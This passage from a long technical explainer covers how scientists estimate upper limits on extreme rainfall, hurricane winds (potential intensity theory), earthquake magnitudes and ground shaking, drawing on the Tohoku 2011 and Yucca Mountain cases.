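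If analysts have already maximized the storms with moisture maps for today's climate, adding the increase since 1961–1990 would count that warming twice and, in the example, inflate the estimate by 8 percent.

The Australian guide is not mandatory, and it doesn't specify which emissions scenario to use. Two engineers could follow it correctly and arrive at different spillway sizes because they expect different amounts of warming.

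### Rerunning a storm in a weather model

An adjustment factor multiplies all of a storm's rainfall by one number. With a weather model, researchers can instead calculate how the storm might respond. They start from a reanalysis of the large-scale weather during the storm and run a detailed model with grid points about 1 to 5 km apart, close enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. They repeat the run with slightly different starting conditions and compare the simulated rainfall with measurements.

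Once the model reproduces the storm reasonably well, researchers can make the incoming air moister, or shift the storm's path so that it strikes a different basin, and run the model again. The version that brings the most rain to the basin is an estimate of the basin's PMP. Because the model simulates air rising over the real terrain, researchers don't need separate factors for mountains and moisture barriers.

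The result can differ considerably from the hand calculation. In the earlier example, raising the dew point by 3 °C multiplied the rain by 1.30 and left the storm's shape and path unchanged. In a model, the heat from the extra vapour also changes the air pressure, the winds and the storm's movement. More rain may fall over the sea or on a mountain range upwind, leaving less for the basin. The run with the most moisture therefore does not always produce the most rain over the basin, so researchers have to try many combinations of moisture and storm position.

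This method still requires judgement about how moist the incoming air could be and how far the storm could move. A model will produce rain from conditions that could never occur together, just as an analyst can transpose a storm to a place it could never reach.

Researchers can also use reconstructed storms to estimate the effect of warming. They add the temperature and moisture changes from a global climate model to the original weather, then rerun the storm. If it drops 400 mm in the historical run and 470 mm in a world 2 °C warmer, the growth rate is

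α = (470 / 400)^(1/2) − 1 = 0.084

or 8.4 percent per degree, which would raise a 600 mm PMP to 705 mm. The National Academies prefer rates from such simulations to a fixed 7 percent, because the model includes changes in the storm's strength and efficiency. But the method starts from the same weather pattern each time, so it can't show whether such patterns will become more common.

The National Academies cite 2022 work by Mahoney and colleagues that successfully simulated several storms that set the PMP, most notably atmospheric rivers striking mountains. Simulations of other historical storms failed, and short, small storms were especially difficult. This is a serious limitation because two such storms, at Smethport and D'Hanis, control the short-duration PMP over large parts of the country. Their development depended on local details that nobody measured at the time.

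### Reading a rare rainfall from simulated years

In the long term, the National Academies want to replace maximization and transposition. Models would simulate thousands of years of ordinary weather over the whole country, and the PMP at each place would be the depth with a chosen, very low AEP.

Each simulation would cover about 30 years, such as 1981–2010 or 2041–2070. Small changes to the starting conditions would give each run different day-to-day weather but the same climate. A hundred runs of the same period would provide 3,000 years of weather from one climate, longer than any rain gauge record.

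Even 3,000 years is short for this purpose. At any one site, only about three of those years should have rainfall above the 1-in-1,000 depth, and there is a 3 percent chance that any will exceed the 1-in-100,000 depth. Analysts would still have to fit an extreme value distribution and extrapolate.

The extra data would still make the estimate much more precise. In the earlier rainfall distribution with a shape parameter of 0.05, the 1-in-100,000 depth is 567 mm. If only the shape parameter is uncertain, 100 years of data give a 95 percent range of about 320 to 1,320 mm, and 3,000 years narrow it to about 500 to 650 mm.

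This comparison uses the largest storm of each year, but in many places most of those storms are a different type from the ones that cause the rare extremes. The National Academies therefore recommend using only rainfalls above a high threshold. If rainfall exceeds the threshold once every ten years on average, 3,000 simulated years contain about 300 such events, so analysts need ten times as many years to get the same precision as with annual maxima.

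Simulating that much weather at kilometre scale would require enormous computing power. A cheaper approach is to search coarse global simulations for weather patterns that could produce an extreme storm, and run the detailed model only for those. Suppose a suitable pattern occurs once in 200 years and one in 50 detailed runs exceeds a certain depth. The AEP of that depth is then

1/200 × 1/50 = 1/10,000

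provided no other pattern can produce as much rain. The approach suits hurricanes and atmospheric rivers, which coarse models can at least represent. It is less suitable for cloudbursts, which may depend on conditions too small for those models to show.

### Deciding when the models are good enough

More simulations reduce random error but don't correct a model's bias. If a model makes cloudbursts 20 percent too weak, simulating 30,000 years instead of 3,000 will make its estimate of rainfall depth more precise, but the estimate will still be too low.

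The National Academies therefore recommend a Model Evaluation Project, run by NOAA, to decide when models are ready to replace the traditional method. Researchers would first reconstruct individual major storms and compare their size, movement and rainfall with observations. They would then simulate several years or decades continuously and check whether extreme storms of each type occur as often as they should. Radar records from 2000 to 2024 would provide much of the evidence.

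A model would have to reproduce short, intense storms and storms over mountains, and do so for the right physical reasons. Otherwise, its rainfall total could be right only because two errors cancel, such as an updraft that is too strong and a cloud that turns too little of its water into rain. Those errors might not cancel in a warmer climate.

These tests can't directly check the rainfall that matters most for PMP. Twenty-five years of radar data can show whether a model gets the 10-year storm right in many places, but they contain little evidence about the 100,000-year storm in any of them. A model that passed would deserve more trust than a curve fitted to one gauge, because it would represent how storms work, but its estimates of the rarest storms would still be untested.

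In their 2024 report, the National Academies expected improvements to the traditional method within six years and expected the long-term, model-based method to be ready in 10 to 15 years, between 2034 and 2039. The estimates that NOAA plans to start issuing by June 2030 would therefore come from the improved traditional method, which still provides neither an AEP nor a statistically sound margin of error.

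### Machine-learned ensembles

Machine learning could produce large ensembles with a small fraction of the computing. Researchers would train a program, called an emulator, on detailed simulations until it could generate similar weather by itself. The National Academies cite an emulator that Watt-Meyer and colleagues described in 2024, which imitated a coarse global model and ran stably for several simulated years. This is encouraging, but a stable emulator won't necessarily produce extreme storms as often as it should.

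The rarest storms are a particular problem for emulators. Suppose an emulator learns from 3,000 simulated years and then generates a million. At a given site, about ten of the million years should have rainfall above the 1-in-100,000 depth, but the training data probably included no such year. The emulator has to extrapolate to these storms, as a fitted curve does, but its assumptions are harder to inspect than the curve's. If it makes the storms too weak or too rare, the resulting estimate will look precise but be too low.

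The emulator might learn about such storms from other places. Training data covering 1,000 independent basins would contain about 30 rainfalls above the local 1-in-100,000 depth. But using them would amount to transposing storms again, with the emulator instead of an analyst determining where each kind of storm can occur.

StormGen generated large, realistic-looking storms from Harvey's first hour, but an engineer also needs to know how often such storms should occur. Researchers could test an emulator by removing the largest storms from its training data and checking whether it still produces storms that large as often as the detailed model does. For future climates, the National Academies suggest training emulators on detailed simulations of those climates, so that they don't infer the effects of warming from today's weather alone. Any errors in the detailed model would carry over to those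 simulations and to the emulator.

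## Potential intensity: the thermodynamic limit on hurricane winds

Hurricane winds have a formula for their upper limit, but rainfall does not. Better weather models won't supply one, though they may one day give a reliable rainfall depth for a very rare storm. The wind limit, called potential intensity, is the greatest wind speed that heat from the ocean can sustain in a hurricane, given the sea temperature and the condition of the air above it. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the theory in 1986. It also applies to typhoons, which are the hurricanes of the western Pacific. Because the formula uses sea and air conditions instead of records of past storms, meteorologists can calculate the limit even where nobody has recorded a great storm.

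### The hurricane as a heat engine

Meteorologists recognized around 1950 that hurricanes get their energy from the heat of the sea. *The climate system and the second law of thermodynamics*, a 2021 review, dates the first estimate of a maximum wind to 1951. Emanuel advanced this work by treating the storm as a Carnot engine, an idealized engine that turns the largest possible share of its heat into work.

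*Tropical Cyclones* (Emanuel, 2003) describes the cycle. Air spirals inward over the sea and takes up heat, mostly through evaporation. At the eyewall, the ring of tall cloud around the eye, it rises, expands and cools. It then flows out near the top of the storm, radiates heat to space, and sinks far from the centre. In real storms the loop isn't closed, because the outflowing air mixes with other weather systems, but simulated storms with closed loops behave much like real ones.

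Most of the work a hurricane does as a heat engine goes into friction between the wind and the sea, which turns it back into heat. *Dissipative Heating and Hurricane Intensity* (Bister and Emanuel, 1998) added this recycled heat to the theory.

The limit comes from comparing the heat supply with the friction, for each square metre of sea under the strongest wind. The two sources of heat are

heat from the sea = Ck × ρ × V × (k* − k)

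heat from friction = CD × ρ × V³

V is the wind speed and ρ the density of the air. The enthalpy k is the heat content of a kilogram of air near the surface, including the latent heat in its water vapour, and k* is the enthalpy the same air would have if it were saturated and as warm as the sea. The coefficients Ck and CD measure how readily the air and sea exchange heat and momentum, respectively.

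By Carnot's theorem, an engine that takes in heat at temperature Ts and gives it up at To can turn at most (Ts − To)/Ts of that heat into work. Here Ts is the temperature of the sea surface and To that of the outflowing air, both in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. The storm holds steady when the work it produces equals the work it loses to friction:

(Ts − To)/Ts × [Ck ρ V (k* − k) + CD ρ V³] = CD ρ V³

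Dividing by ρV and collecting the terms in V² gives

V² = (Ck/CD) × (Ts − To)/To × (k* − k)

Wind speed has a maximum because energy losses to friction grow much faster than the heat supply as winds strengthen. Doubling the wind speed doubles the heat drawn from the sea but multiplies the energy lost to friction by eight. A storm with winds above V therefore loses energy faster than it gains it and weakens.

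Suppose the sea is at 302 K (29 °C), the outflow is at 200 K (−73 °C), Ck/CD is 0.9 and the enthalpy difference is 12,600 joules per kilogram. Then

V² = 0.9 × 102/200 × 12,600 = 5,783

and V is about 76 metres per second, or 170 mph.

Without the recycled heat, the denominator would be 302 instead of 200 and the limit would be 62 m/s. Bister and Emanuel estimated that recycled heat raises the limit by about 20 percent, but when Zhang and Altshuler added it to a simulated storm, the strongest surface wind rose by only about 10 percent. Makarieva and colleagues argued that this heat doesn't raise the limit at all. In their reply, Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel (2020) accepted that recycled heat can warm the incoming air and so reduce the heat drawn from the sea, but found that this reduces the effect on the limit without eliminating it.

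The formula also includes a feedback. As the wind strengthens, the pressure under the eyewall falls, which raises k* and allows a stronger wind. According to Emanuel, this adds about 40 percent to the maximum wind in typical tropical conditions. Over a much hotter sea, friction could not balance the feedback, and the formula would have no solution and so would set no limit on the wind. Simulations suggest that this would require water of at least 50 °C, which is far warmer than today's oceans but might occur after the impact of a large asteroid.

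### The uncertain exchange ratio

Meteorologists can measure the temperatures well, but the ratio Ck/CD is much harder to determine. The table varies this ratio and keeps the example's other values. The last column gives the category on the Saffir–Simpson scale, which ranks hurricanes from 1 to 5 by wind speed.

| Ck/CD | Limit (m/s) | Limit (mph) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57 | 127 | 3 |
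| 0.7 | 67 | 150 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 170 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 179 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 88 | 196 | 5 |

In 2003, reliable direct measurements of the exchange covered only winds up to 25 m/s, which is below hurricane strength. In that range, drag increased with the wind as the sea grew rougher, but the measurements showed little sign that heat transfer increased as fast. Emanuel pointed out that if this pattern continued, no storm could get much stronger than a marginal hurricane. Far stronger storms exist, so the pattern must change at higher wind speeds.

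Sea spray is one candidate. A droplet thrown into the air reaches its lowest temperature after only about 1 percent of its mass evaporates. If it then falls back, it cools the sea, so the air must have gained the heat. Simulated hurricanes were very sensitive to how researchers represented this process.

Emanuel assumed a ratio of 1 for lack of better knowledge, then judged from the winds of real storms that the true value might be slightly lower. The wind limit therefore depends more on the storm record than its derivation suggests, though only through this ratio.

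### How close real storms come

Emanuel (2000), in *A Statistical Analysis of Tropical Cyclone Intensity*, compared each storm's peak wind with the calculated wind limit at the place and time of the peak. He used Atlantic storms from 1958 onward and western Pacific storms from 1970 onward, periods with better measurements. He reduced the calculated limits by 20 percent because friction slows the air near the surface and forecasters rate storms by the wind at a height of 10 metres.

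He excluded storms that had weakened because they reached land or colder water, which left 56 hurricanes in the Atlantic and 73 in the Pacific. Their peak winds were spread almost evenly between hurricane strength and about 90 percent of the calculated limit. Hurricane strength was about half the average limit, so an even spread implies that roughly a quarter of these hurricanes reached 80 percent of their limit.

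This pattern is very different from that of extreme rain. Emanuel fitted a curve in which the number of storms with winds above v is proportional to (b − v)^c, where b is the upper limit. The exponent c was 1.20 in the Atlantic and 0.99 in the Pacific. These exponents correspond to generalized Pareto shape parameters of about −0.8 and −1.0, whereas the rain gauge surveys found averages around +0.1. Records of a hundred or so storms are enough to reveal an upper limit on hurricane winds, but a century of rainfall records at one site could not reveal a limit on rain.

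The test supports the existence of a limit more strongly than its exact value. If the assumed ratio Ck/CD were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the peaks would still be evenly spread, but they would end at a different percentage of the calculated limit. Emanuel suggested that his limits were about 10 percent too high, either because the ratio was too large or because he had not reduced the winds enough for surface friction. If the ratio were the only cause, its true value would be about 0.81.

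Storms also spend little time near their peaks. Before a hurricane reaches its greatest strength, Emanuel found, the chance of observing a wind above a fraction v of the limit is proportional to

1 − v + v ln(v)

This expression is 0.153 for half the limit and 0.005 for 90 percent of it, so observations above half the limit are about 30 times as common as those above 90 percent. In computer models, perfectly round storms strengthen to the limit and stay there, whereas real hurricanes usually peak sharply and then decline.

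A hurricane can fall short of its potential intensity because it stirs up cold water from below. Emanuel calculated that under average tropical conditions, cooling the sea beneath the storm by 2.5 °C would reduce the enthalpy difference to zero. If the difference shrinks in proportion, 1 °C of cooling removes 40 percent of it and lowers the limit in the example from 76 to 59 m/s. Winds that change with height can also weaken a storm by disrupting its structure.

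Some storms exceed the local limit. A hurricane that moves quickly over colder water can keep its strong winds for a while after the limit has dropped. This is compatible with the theory, which describes the wind that conditions can sustain. A more serious problem is that the calculated limit is sometimes too low. *An evaluation of thermodynamic estimates of climatological maximum potential tropical cyclone intensity* (2000) found that Emanuel's method at times underestimated the limit for stations in the North Atlantic and northwest Pacific, for reasons that included unusually warm air aloft and high surface pressure.

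### Patricia and Melissa

Hurricane Patricia, in the eastern Pacific in 2015, had the strongest winds of any storm discussed here. CBS News gives NOAA's figure as 215 mph (96 m/s), well above the 76 m/s limit in the example. Patricia's own limit depended on the sea and air where it peaked, so the wind speed alone isn't enough to tell whether the storm exceeded it. With the example's other values unchanged, the formula gives a limit of 96 m/s when the enthalpy difference is about 20,100 joules per kilogram.

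The same is true of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. The National Hurricane Center's final report, released in February 2026, put the storm's strongest sustained wind at 190 mph (85 m/s). According to WeatherNation's *Anniversary*, this tied the Atlantic record set by Hurricane Allen in 1980, and Melissa's central pressure fell to 892 millibars. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Hurricane Melissa ties record for strongest storm in Atlantic history* reports that the estimate at landfall had been 185 mph. Even a 3 percent revision could determine whether a storm near its limit appears to exceed it.

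The Weather Network's *305 km/h* reports that Melissa also produced a record gust of 406 km/h (113 m/s). This is not evidence against the theory either, because a gust is brief and local, while potential intensity limits the sustained wind around the storm. Similarly, a single rain gauge can collect more than the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) for 10 square miles without contradicting that limit.

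### Superintense storms

Computer models posed a harder challenge to the theory. In 2001 Hausman noticed that simulating round hurricanes on a finer grid produced winds stronger than any observed in similar conditions. Two years later Persing and Montgomery found that such winds could greatly exceed Emanuel's limit, and named the effect "superintensity". In *Optimal Hurricanes*, they concluded that no known consistent theory could predict storms so intense.

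They suspected that air from the eye was strengthening the storm beyond the limit. The air at the bottom of the eye is extremely warm and moist, and some of it can mix into the eyewall, where it provides heat that the theory leaves out. In his thesis, Persing reported that this heat could explain most of the superintensity in the simulated storm, and called for a new limit that included it.

Aircraft collected unusually detailed measurements inside Hurricane Isabel on 12–14 September 2003, while it was at category 5. Montgomery and colleagues (2006) argued from these measurements that heat from the eye could let the average wind around a storm exceed Emanuel's limit. Bell and Montgomery, in *Observed Structure, Evolution, and Potential Intensity of Category 5 Hurricane Isabel (2003)*, also classed Isabel as superintense.

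In *An Evaluation of Hurricane Superintensity in Axisymmetric Numerical Models*, Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel (2019) recount how Bryan and Rotunno showed in 2009 that simulated hurricanes can exceed the theoretical limit mainly because the original theory limits only the gradient wind, rather than because of heat from the eye. The gradient wind is the speed at which the outward forces on circling air balance the inward pull of low pressure. Air that rushes towards the centre can overshoot this balance and circle faster for a time. When Bryan and Rotunno reduced the turbulent mixing in their model, the wind around the storm rose from below the gradient-wind limit to 150 percent of it.

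Real storms mix more than that, which keeps their winds closer to balance, but observers have found winds up to 10 m/s faster than the gradient wind in some storms. That difference would be enough to explain the few observed cases of superintensity.

Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel therefore compared each of three winds with its own limit in the same simulations: the gradient wind, the actual wind around the storm, and the wind at the surface. With little mixing, all three exceeded their limits only slightly. Most of the apparent superintensity had come from comparing one kind of wind with the limit for another.

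This is a good defence of the theory, but the limit for the actual wind around the storm is of little use to planners as a ceiling. It includes a term for the rotation and updraft at the point of strongest wind. Both depend on the storm itself, so nobody can calculate the limit from the environment in advance.

The surface-wind limit looks more useful because it doesn't assume that the wind is in balance. Bister and Emanuel had already derived their formula a second way, from the storm's energy and entropy, and found that the effect of unbalanced flow was about a thousand times smaller than the other terms. The 2019 derivation compares two neighbouring loops of air on either side of the strongest wind, so only the eyewall has to behave like an ideal engine. But in 2020 Rousseau-Rizzi and Emanuel acknowledged that this theory is incomplete because it doesn't specify the outflow temperature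 or the enthalpy of the air under the strongest wind.

Makarieva and Nefiodov (2022), in *A critical analysis of the assumptions underlying the formulation of maximum potential*, argue that two requirements of the original derivation conflict. At the point of strongest wind, the key equation requires the air to become warmer towards the centre, while the assumed balance of forces requires it to become cooler. They conclude that the wind there must be faster than the gradient wind, which agrees with the simulations.

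If the 76 m/s in the example is a gradient wind, Emanuel's 20 percent reduction gives 61 m/s at a height of 10 metres. If it is a surface wind, no reduction applies. An engineer who mistakenly reduced a surface wind could underestimate the force on a building by more than a third, because wind force grows with the square of the speed.

### A rising ceiling and a sixth category

Warming generally raises potential intensity by increasing the heat available from the sea. In climate models, cooling from sulphate particles in pollution nearly cancelled the rise in average potential intensity that greenhouse gases would have caused between 1850 and 2005, although the average began to increase after about 1980 as clean air laws took effect.

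Wehner and Kossin (2024), in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, explored adding a sixth category for winds above 86 m/s, or 192 mph. Category 5 now covers all winds of 157 mph or more. Between 1980 and 2021, 197 storms reached category 5, and five of them would have reached category 6. All five occurred in the last nine years of the period. They were Patricia and four western Pacific typhoons, including Haiyan, which devastated the Philippines in 2013. Melissa, with winds of 190 mph, would have been just below the category 6 threshold.

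Five storms are too few to establish a trend. The older records also list eight Pacific storms of that strength between 1955 and 1966, so the recent cluster is unprecedented only if those records are corrected for how analysts estimated winds at the time.

Potential intensity provides better evidence because researchers can calculate it every day, with or without a storm. Wehner and Kossin used a reanalysis to count the days on which it exceeded 86 m/s. The chance of this at a given point in the regions they studied was 2.6 times as high in 1999–2018 as in 1979–1998. They project that 2 °C of warming above preindustrial levels will raise the risk by about 50 percent near the Philippines and double it in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with recent decades.

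A modest rise in the limit can roughly double the share of hurricanes that reach the most extreme wind speeds. If peak winds are spread evenly from 33 m/s up to a limit of 90 m/s, about 7 percent of hurricanes exceed 86 m/s. If the limit rises to 95 m/s and the spread remains even, about 15 percent do. This calculation does not account for changes in the number of hurricanes, which may fall.

Climate models that directly simulate storms disagree widely about the chance of a category 6 storm. At about 2 °C of warming, one gives a 7 percent annual chance of such a storm somewhere in the world. Another projects a fourfold increase from a present chance of 25 percent, which is already higher than observed. Wehner and Kossin warn against taking these results too literally, and note that instabilities missing from the formula might limit real storms to lower wind speeds.

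The case for changing the public scale is less clear. Robert Simpson, one of its inventors, thought a category above 5 was unnecessary because Category 5 winds already cause serious damage to any building. *Cat 6 hurricanes have arrived*, a commentary, replies that this argument is out of date because construction has improved in places such as southern Florida. However, wind directly causes only about 8 percent of hurricane deaths in the United States, compared with 49 percent from storm surge and 27 percent from flooding due to rain. A sixth wind category could make the scale more informative for builders but give most residents little information about their main danger.

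### What hazard modellers gain

One stretch of coast may have only a few strong hurricanes on record. Modellers can pool storms from different places and seasons, where the limit differs, by dividing each storm's wind speed by its own limit to put them all on one scale. Emanuel and Jagger (2010) used this approach to derive return periods for the whole range of hurricane winds, instead of relying on a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which is valid only in the tail.

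Suppose a hurricane peaks over a certain patch of sea once every ten years on average, and the peaks are spread evenly between 33 m/s and a limit of 76 m/s. A peak above 70 m/s then occurs about once in 72 years:

10 × (76 − 33) / (76 − 70) = 72

A peak above 75 m/s occurs about once in 430 years. The limit is only 1 m/s higher, so a designer could use it at little extra cost. For rainfall, by contrast, a fitted endpoint may be far above even the million-year depth.

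An error in the limit greatly changes the estimated probabilities of rare winds. Increasing Ck/CD from 0.9 to 1.0 raises the limit to about 80 m/s and shortens the estimated return period of a peak above 75 m/s from 430 years to 94. Modellers should therefore vary the limit within its uncertainty.

### Why rain has no equivalent

The hurricane formula gives a limit because stronger winds create more friction, until friction uses up all the work the heat can supply. Nobody has identified a process that limits rain in a similar way, and the heat from condensing vapour can even strengthen a storm. Some processes weaken storms, but no known balance between them gives a maximum rate of rainfall, and there is no sign of a maximum in the data.

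Rainfall also accumulates. If two hurricanes reach the same maximum possible wind and rain at the same constant rate, one that holds that wind for five days drops five times as much water as one that holds it for a day. Potential intensity can't be used to set an upper limit even on hurricane rainfall, because its formula doesn't include a storm's size or how slowly it moves.

A hurricane's source of energy is also easier to locate than a rainstorm's source of moisture. The standard theory counts only the heat that air takes up from the sea beneath the eyewall, whereas a rainstorm can collect vapour from a wide region and drop it on one valley. A comparable theory of maximum rainfall would have to set upper limits on the speed of the updraft, the supply of moist air and the time a storm can stay in one place.

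## Maximum earthquakes and the limits of ground shaking

Engineers who design for earthquakes need to know how large an earthquake the nearby faults can produce and how violently it can shake the ground. Both probably have limits, because faults have finite length and rock breaks under enough strain. Before 2011, Japanese officials greatly underestimated the largest earthquake that could occur off the country's northeastern coast. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, analysts set no upper limit on shaking and calculated ground motions that most seismologists thought impossible.

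### The earthquake missing from Japan's maps

Seismologists measure the size of an earthquake by its moment, which is the stiffness of the rock times the area of fault that breaks times the distance it slips. An earthquake of magnitude m has a moment of

M = 10^(1.5m + 9) newton metres

so each whole step in magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32.

The Pacific plate slides beneath Japan at the Japan Trench, off the Tohoku coast. Government mappers divided the trench into segments and assumed they would not break together. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) reports that the mappers expected the largest earthquakes there to have magnitudes between 7 and 8. On 11 March 2011, five segments broke at once in a magnitude 9 earthquake. It released about 150 times the energy of the magnitude 7.5 earthquake that the mappers had considered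 almost certain within 30 years.

A tsunami typically runs up to a height of about twice the slip on the fault, and slip grows roughly with the cube root of the moment. An increase of one magnitude unit therefore makes the wave about three times as high. The 2011 tsunami overtopped sea walls 10 metres high and crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. More than 19,000 people died or went missing. In the city of Kamaishi, which had a $1.6 billion breakwater, 935 people died. Stein and colleagues report that many of them could have evacuated after the warnings but believed they were safe.

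The mappers chose their maximum mainly because the available history seemed to contain no giant earthquake off Tohoku and because a widely accepted theory explained why. In 1980 Ruff and Kanamori had compared the largest known earthquake at each subduction zone, a place where one plate sinks beneath another, with the age and speed of the sinking plate. Magnitude 9 earthquakes had occurred only where the plate was less than 80 million years old and moved faster than 50 mm a year. This pattern made physical sense because a young plate is warmer and more buoyant, so it should press harder against the plate above, and faster sinking should add friction. The theory gave a maximum magnitude of about 8.2 to 8.35 for Tohoku.

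The theory had already failed by 2011. It put the maximum magnitude off Sumatra at about 8, but an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 struck there in 2004. The pattern disappeared with newer data. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and seismologists have been able to measure them reliably only since about 1950, so most subduction zones had not had one in that time. Geologists had also found deposits from a large tsunami that struck the Tohoku area in 869, and some villages had stone tablets warning people not to build below the height of past waves. The official map did not yet fully account for this evidence.

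### Balancing the motion of the plates

Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, estimate the largest earthquakes from the motion of the plates instead. Where two plates lock together, their motion stores up moment that earthquakes must eventually release. The yearly supply is

supply = χ × μ × W × L × u

Here u is the speed of the plates, L and W are the length and width of the locked fault, μ is the stiffness of the rock, and χ is the share of the plate motion that occurs in earthquakes. The rest occurs as slip without earthquakes. If ordinary earthquakes, at their known rate, release too little moment, larger ones must make up the difference.

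By one estimate, plate motion at the trench off Tohoku adds 1.63 × 10²⁰ newton metres of seismic moment a year. An earthquake of magnitude 7.7, about the maximum on the official map, releases 3.5 × 10²⁰. If no earthquake could be larger, the area would need one of that size about every two years to release the moment. But Kagan and Jackson estimate only about one earthquake a year of magnitude 7 or more along the 3,000 km of trench from Japan to Kamchatka. Before 2011, seismologists could explain the shortfall by assuming that the plates mostly slipped without earthquakes, but satellite measurements were showing that strain was building up too fast for that.

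A magnitude 9 earthquake releases as much seismic moment as builds up in about 194 years. Smaller earthquakes also release some of the moment, so the interval between magnitude 9 earthquakes should be longer than that. Kagan and Jackson estimate 300 to 400 years, and other researchers' estimates range from 260 to 1,000 years.

Their method gives a "corner magnitude" of 9.0 to 9.7 for all the major subduction zones. Earthquakes above this magnitude quickly become much rarer but are still possible. They avoid the term "maximum magnitude" because they see no scientific evidence that such figures are the largest possible. Extrapolating their curves, they estimate that a magnitude 10 earthquake might occur somewhere in the world every 475 to 1,750 years.

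The method is imprecise. Doubling W or χ changes the result by about 0.6 magnitude units, and an earlier calculation with different assumptions gave only 8.5 to 8.7, which is still well above 7.7. The argument does not rely entirely on hindsight, because Bird and Kagan published a corner magnitude of about 9.6 for subduction zones in 2004, and McCaffrey calculated a maximum of 9.0 for Japan in 2008, with a recurrence time of about 530 years.

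### What an earthquake catalogue can't show

Without information about plate motion, a seismologist might try to estimate the maximum magnitude from a catalogue of past earthquakes. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, each one-unit increase in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. A common model follows this law up to a maximum magnitude and allows no earthquakes above it. In *Estimation of the maximum magnitude in the framework of a doubly-truncated Gutenberg-Richter model*, Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011) proved that a confidence interval for that maximum, calculated from a catalogue, usually has no upper limit at the confidence levels people normally want.

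As with rainfall records, if the true maximum is far above the largest recorded event, its exact value has little effect on what a catalogue contains. Suppose a region has had 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, and the largest was 8.0. The table shows the chance that none of the 1,000 would exceed 8.0 for different true maxima.

| True maximum magnitude | Chance that none of 1,000 earthquakes exceeds 8.0 |
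|---|---|
| 8.0 | 100% |
| 8.5 | 50% |
| 9.0 | 41% |
| None | 37% |

A maximum can be excluded with 95 percent confidence only if a catalogue like this one would occur less than 5 percent of the time under that maximum. None of these possibilities comes close to being excluded, so the interval runs from 8.0 to infinity. A seismologist willing to accept 50 percent confidence could report an upper bound of 8.5, but that confidence is too low for designing a nuclear plant. Excluding the no-maximum case at 95 percent would take about 3,000 earthquakes with none above 8.0. In a region whose true maximum was 9, a catalogue of 1,000 earthquakes would yield a finite 95 percent upper bound only about 6 percent of the time.

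Kagan and Jackson fitted a curve to earthquakes between Japan and Kamchatka from 1977 to 2010. Their best estimate of the corner magnitude was 8.7, with a lower limit of about 8.2 and no finite upper limit. The catalogue was still useful, because the lower limit on the corner magnitude was above the official maximum for Tohoku.

Other statisticians are more hopeful. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) argues for newer methods designed for distributions with a cut-off, and applies them to the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands. Such methods may improve the best estimate, particularly when the cut-off is within the range of the data, but they can't provide information about earthquakes that have not happened. *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?* (2014) accepts that catalogues constrain the maximum poorly and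 instead tests which of two proposed values fits the data better. Even this comparison is lopsided, because a single earthquake of magnitude 8.1 would rule out a maximum of 8, whereas the quiet catalogue in the example is only about two and a half times as likely under a maximum of 8 as under one of 9.

### Impossible shaking at Yucca Mountain

The US government chose Yucca Mountain as the site of an underground store for its most radioactive waste. Planners wanted to consider events with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening during the store's 10,000-year lifetime, which is an annual probability of 1 in 100 million. *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when analysts extended a 1998 study of the site's earthquake hazard to that probability. Accelerations are in g, the acceleration of gravity.

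| Annual probability | Peak acceleration (g) | Peak ground velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 | 6.5 |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 | 13 |

The highest ground velocities recorded in earthquakes are about 2 to 3 m/s. *Evaluation of Nevada Test Site Ground Motion and Rock Property Data* notes that scientists believed shaking of about 10 g was physically impossible but had no generally accepted way to set a limit.

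The numbers became so large because the analysts set no upper limit on the distribution of possible shaking. The main faults near the site produce a large earthquake roughly once in 100,000 years. About one in 1,000 of those earthquakes would therefore exceed the level of shaking that has an annual probability of 1 in 100 million. If the median earthquake shakes the site at 0.5 m/s, the 1-in-1,000 value is about 3 m/s when one standard deviation multiplies shaking by 1.8, and about 11 m/s when it multiplies shaking by 2.7. The result depends heavily on how widely the experts think shaking can vary, and the 1998 study included some models with a very wide spread.

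Andrews's *Deterministic Modeling of Physically-Limited Ground Motion* proposed two physical principles for finding a limit on ground shaking. A fault can release only as much stress as it holds, and the rock between the fault and the site can transmit only as much stress as its strength allows.

In *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007) applied these principles to the Solitario Canyon Fault, about a kilometre from the site. In their computer model, friction on the fault falls from 0.7 to 0.1 as it slips, which releases nearly all the stress. They also chose a rupture speed that would make waves from every part of the fault arrive at the site together. The simulated earthquake moves the ground surface by 15 metres, more than twice the largest known displacement from an earthquake on this type of fault.

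If the rock behaves elastically and never breaks, the peak velocity at the site is 4.3 m/s horizontally and 5.8 m/s vertically, both less than half of 13 m/s. If the rock yields when the stress exceeds its strength, the peaks fall to 3.6 and 4.3 m/s. Laboratory tests showed that a weak, porous layer beneath the site would crush under such shaking, which could reduce the vertical peak to about 3.1 m/s.

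These limits are uncertain. Reducing the friction to zero and starting with slightly more stress would raise the velocities by a third, but three-dimensional calculations give only about 0.6 times the velocities of the two-dimensional model. Duan and Day (2010), in *Sensitivity Study of Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain*, found that the result is sensitive to the angle of the fault at depth and the strength of the shallow rock. None of these changes makes 13 m/s look plausible. The limit applies only to earthquakes, though, and underground nuclear tests in the same region shook nearby ground at 5 to 10 m/s.

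### Rocks that should have fallen

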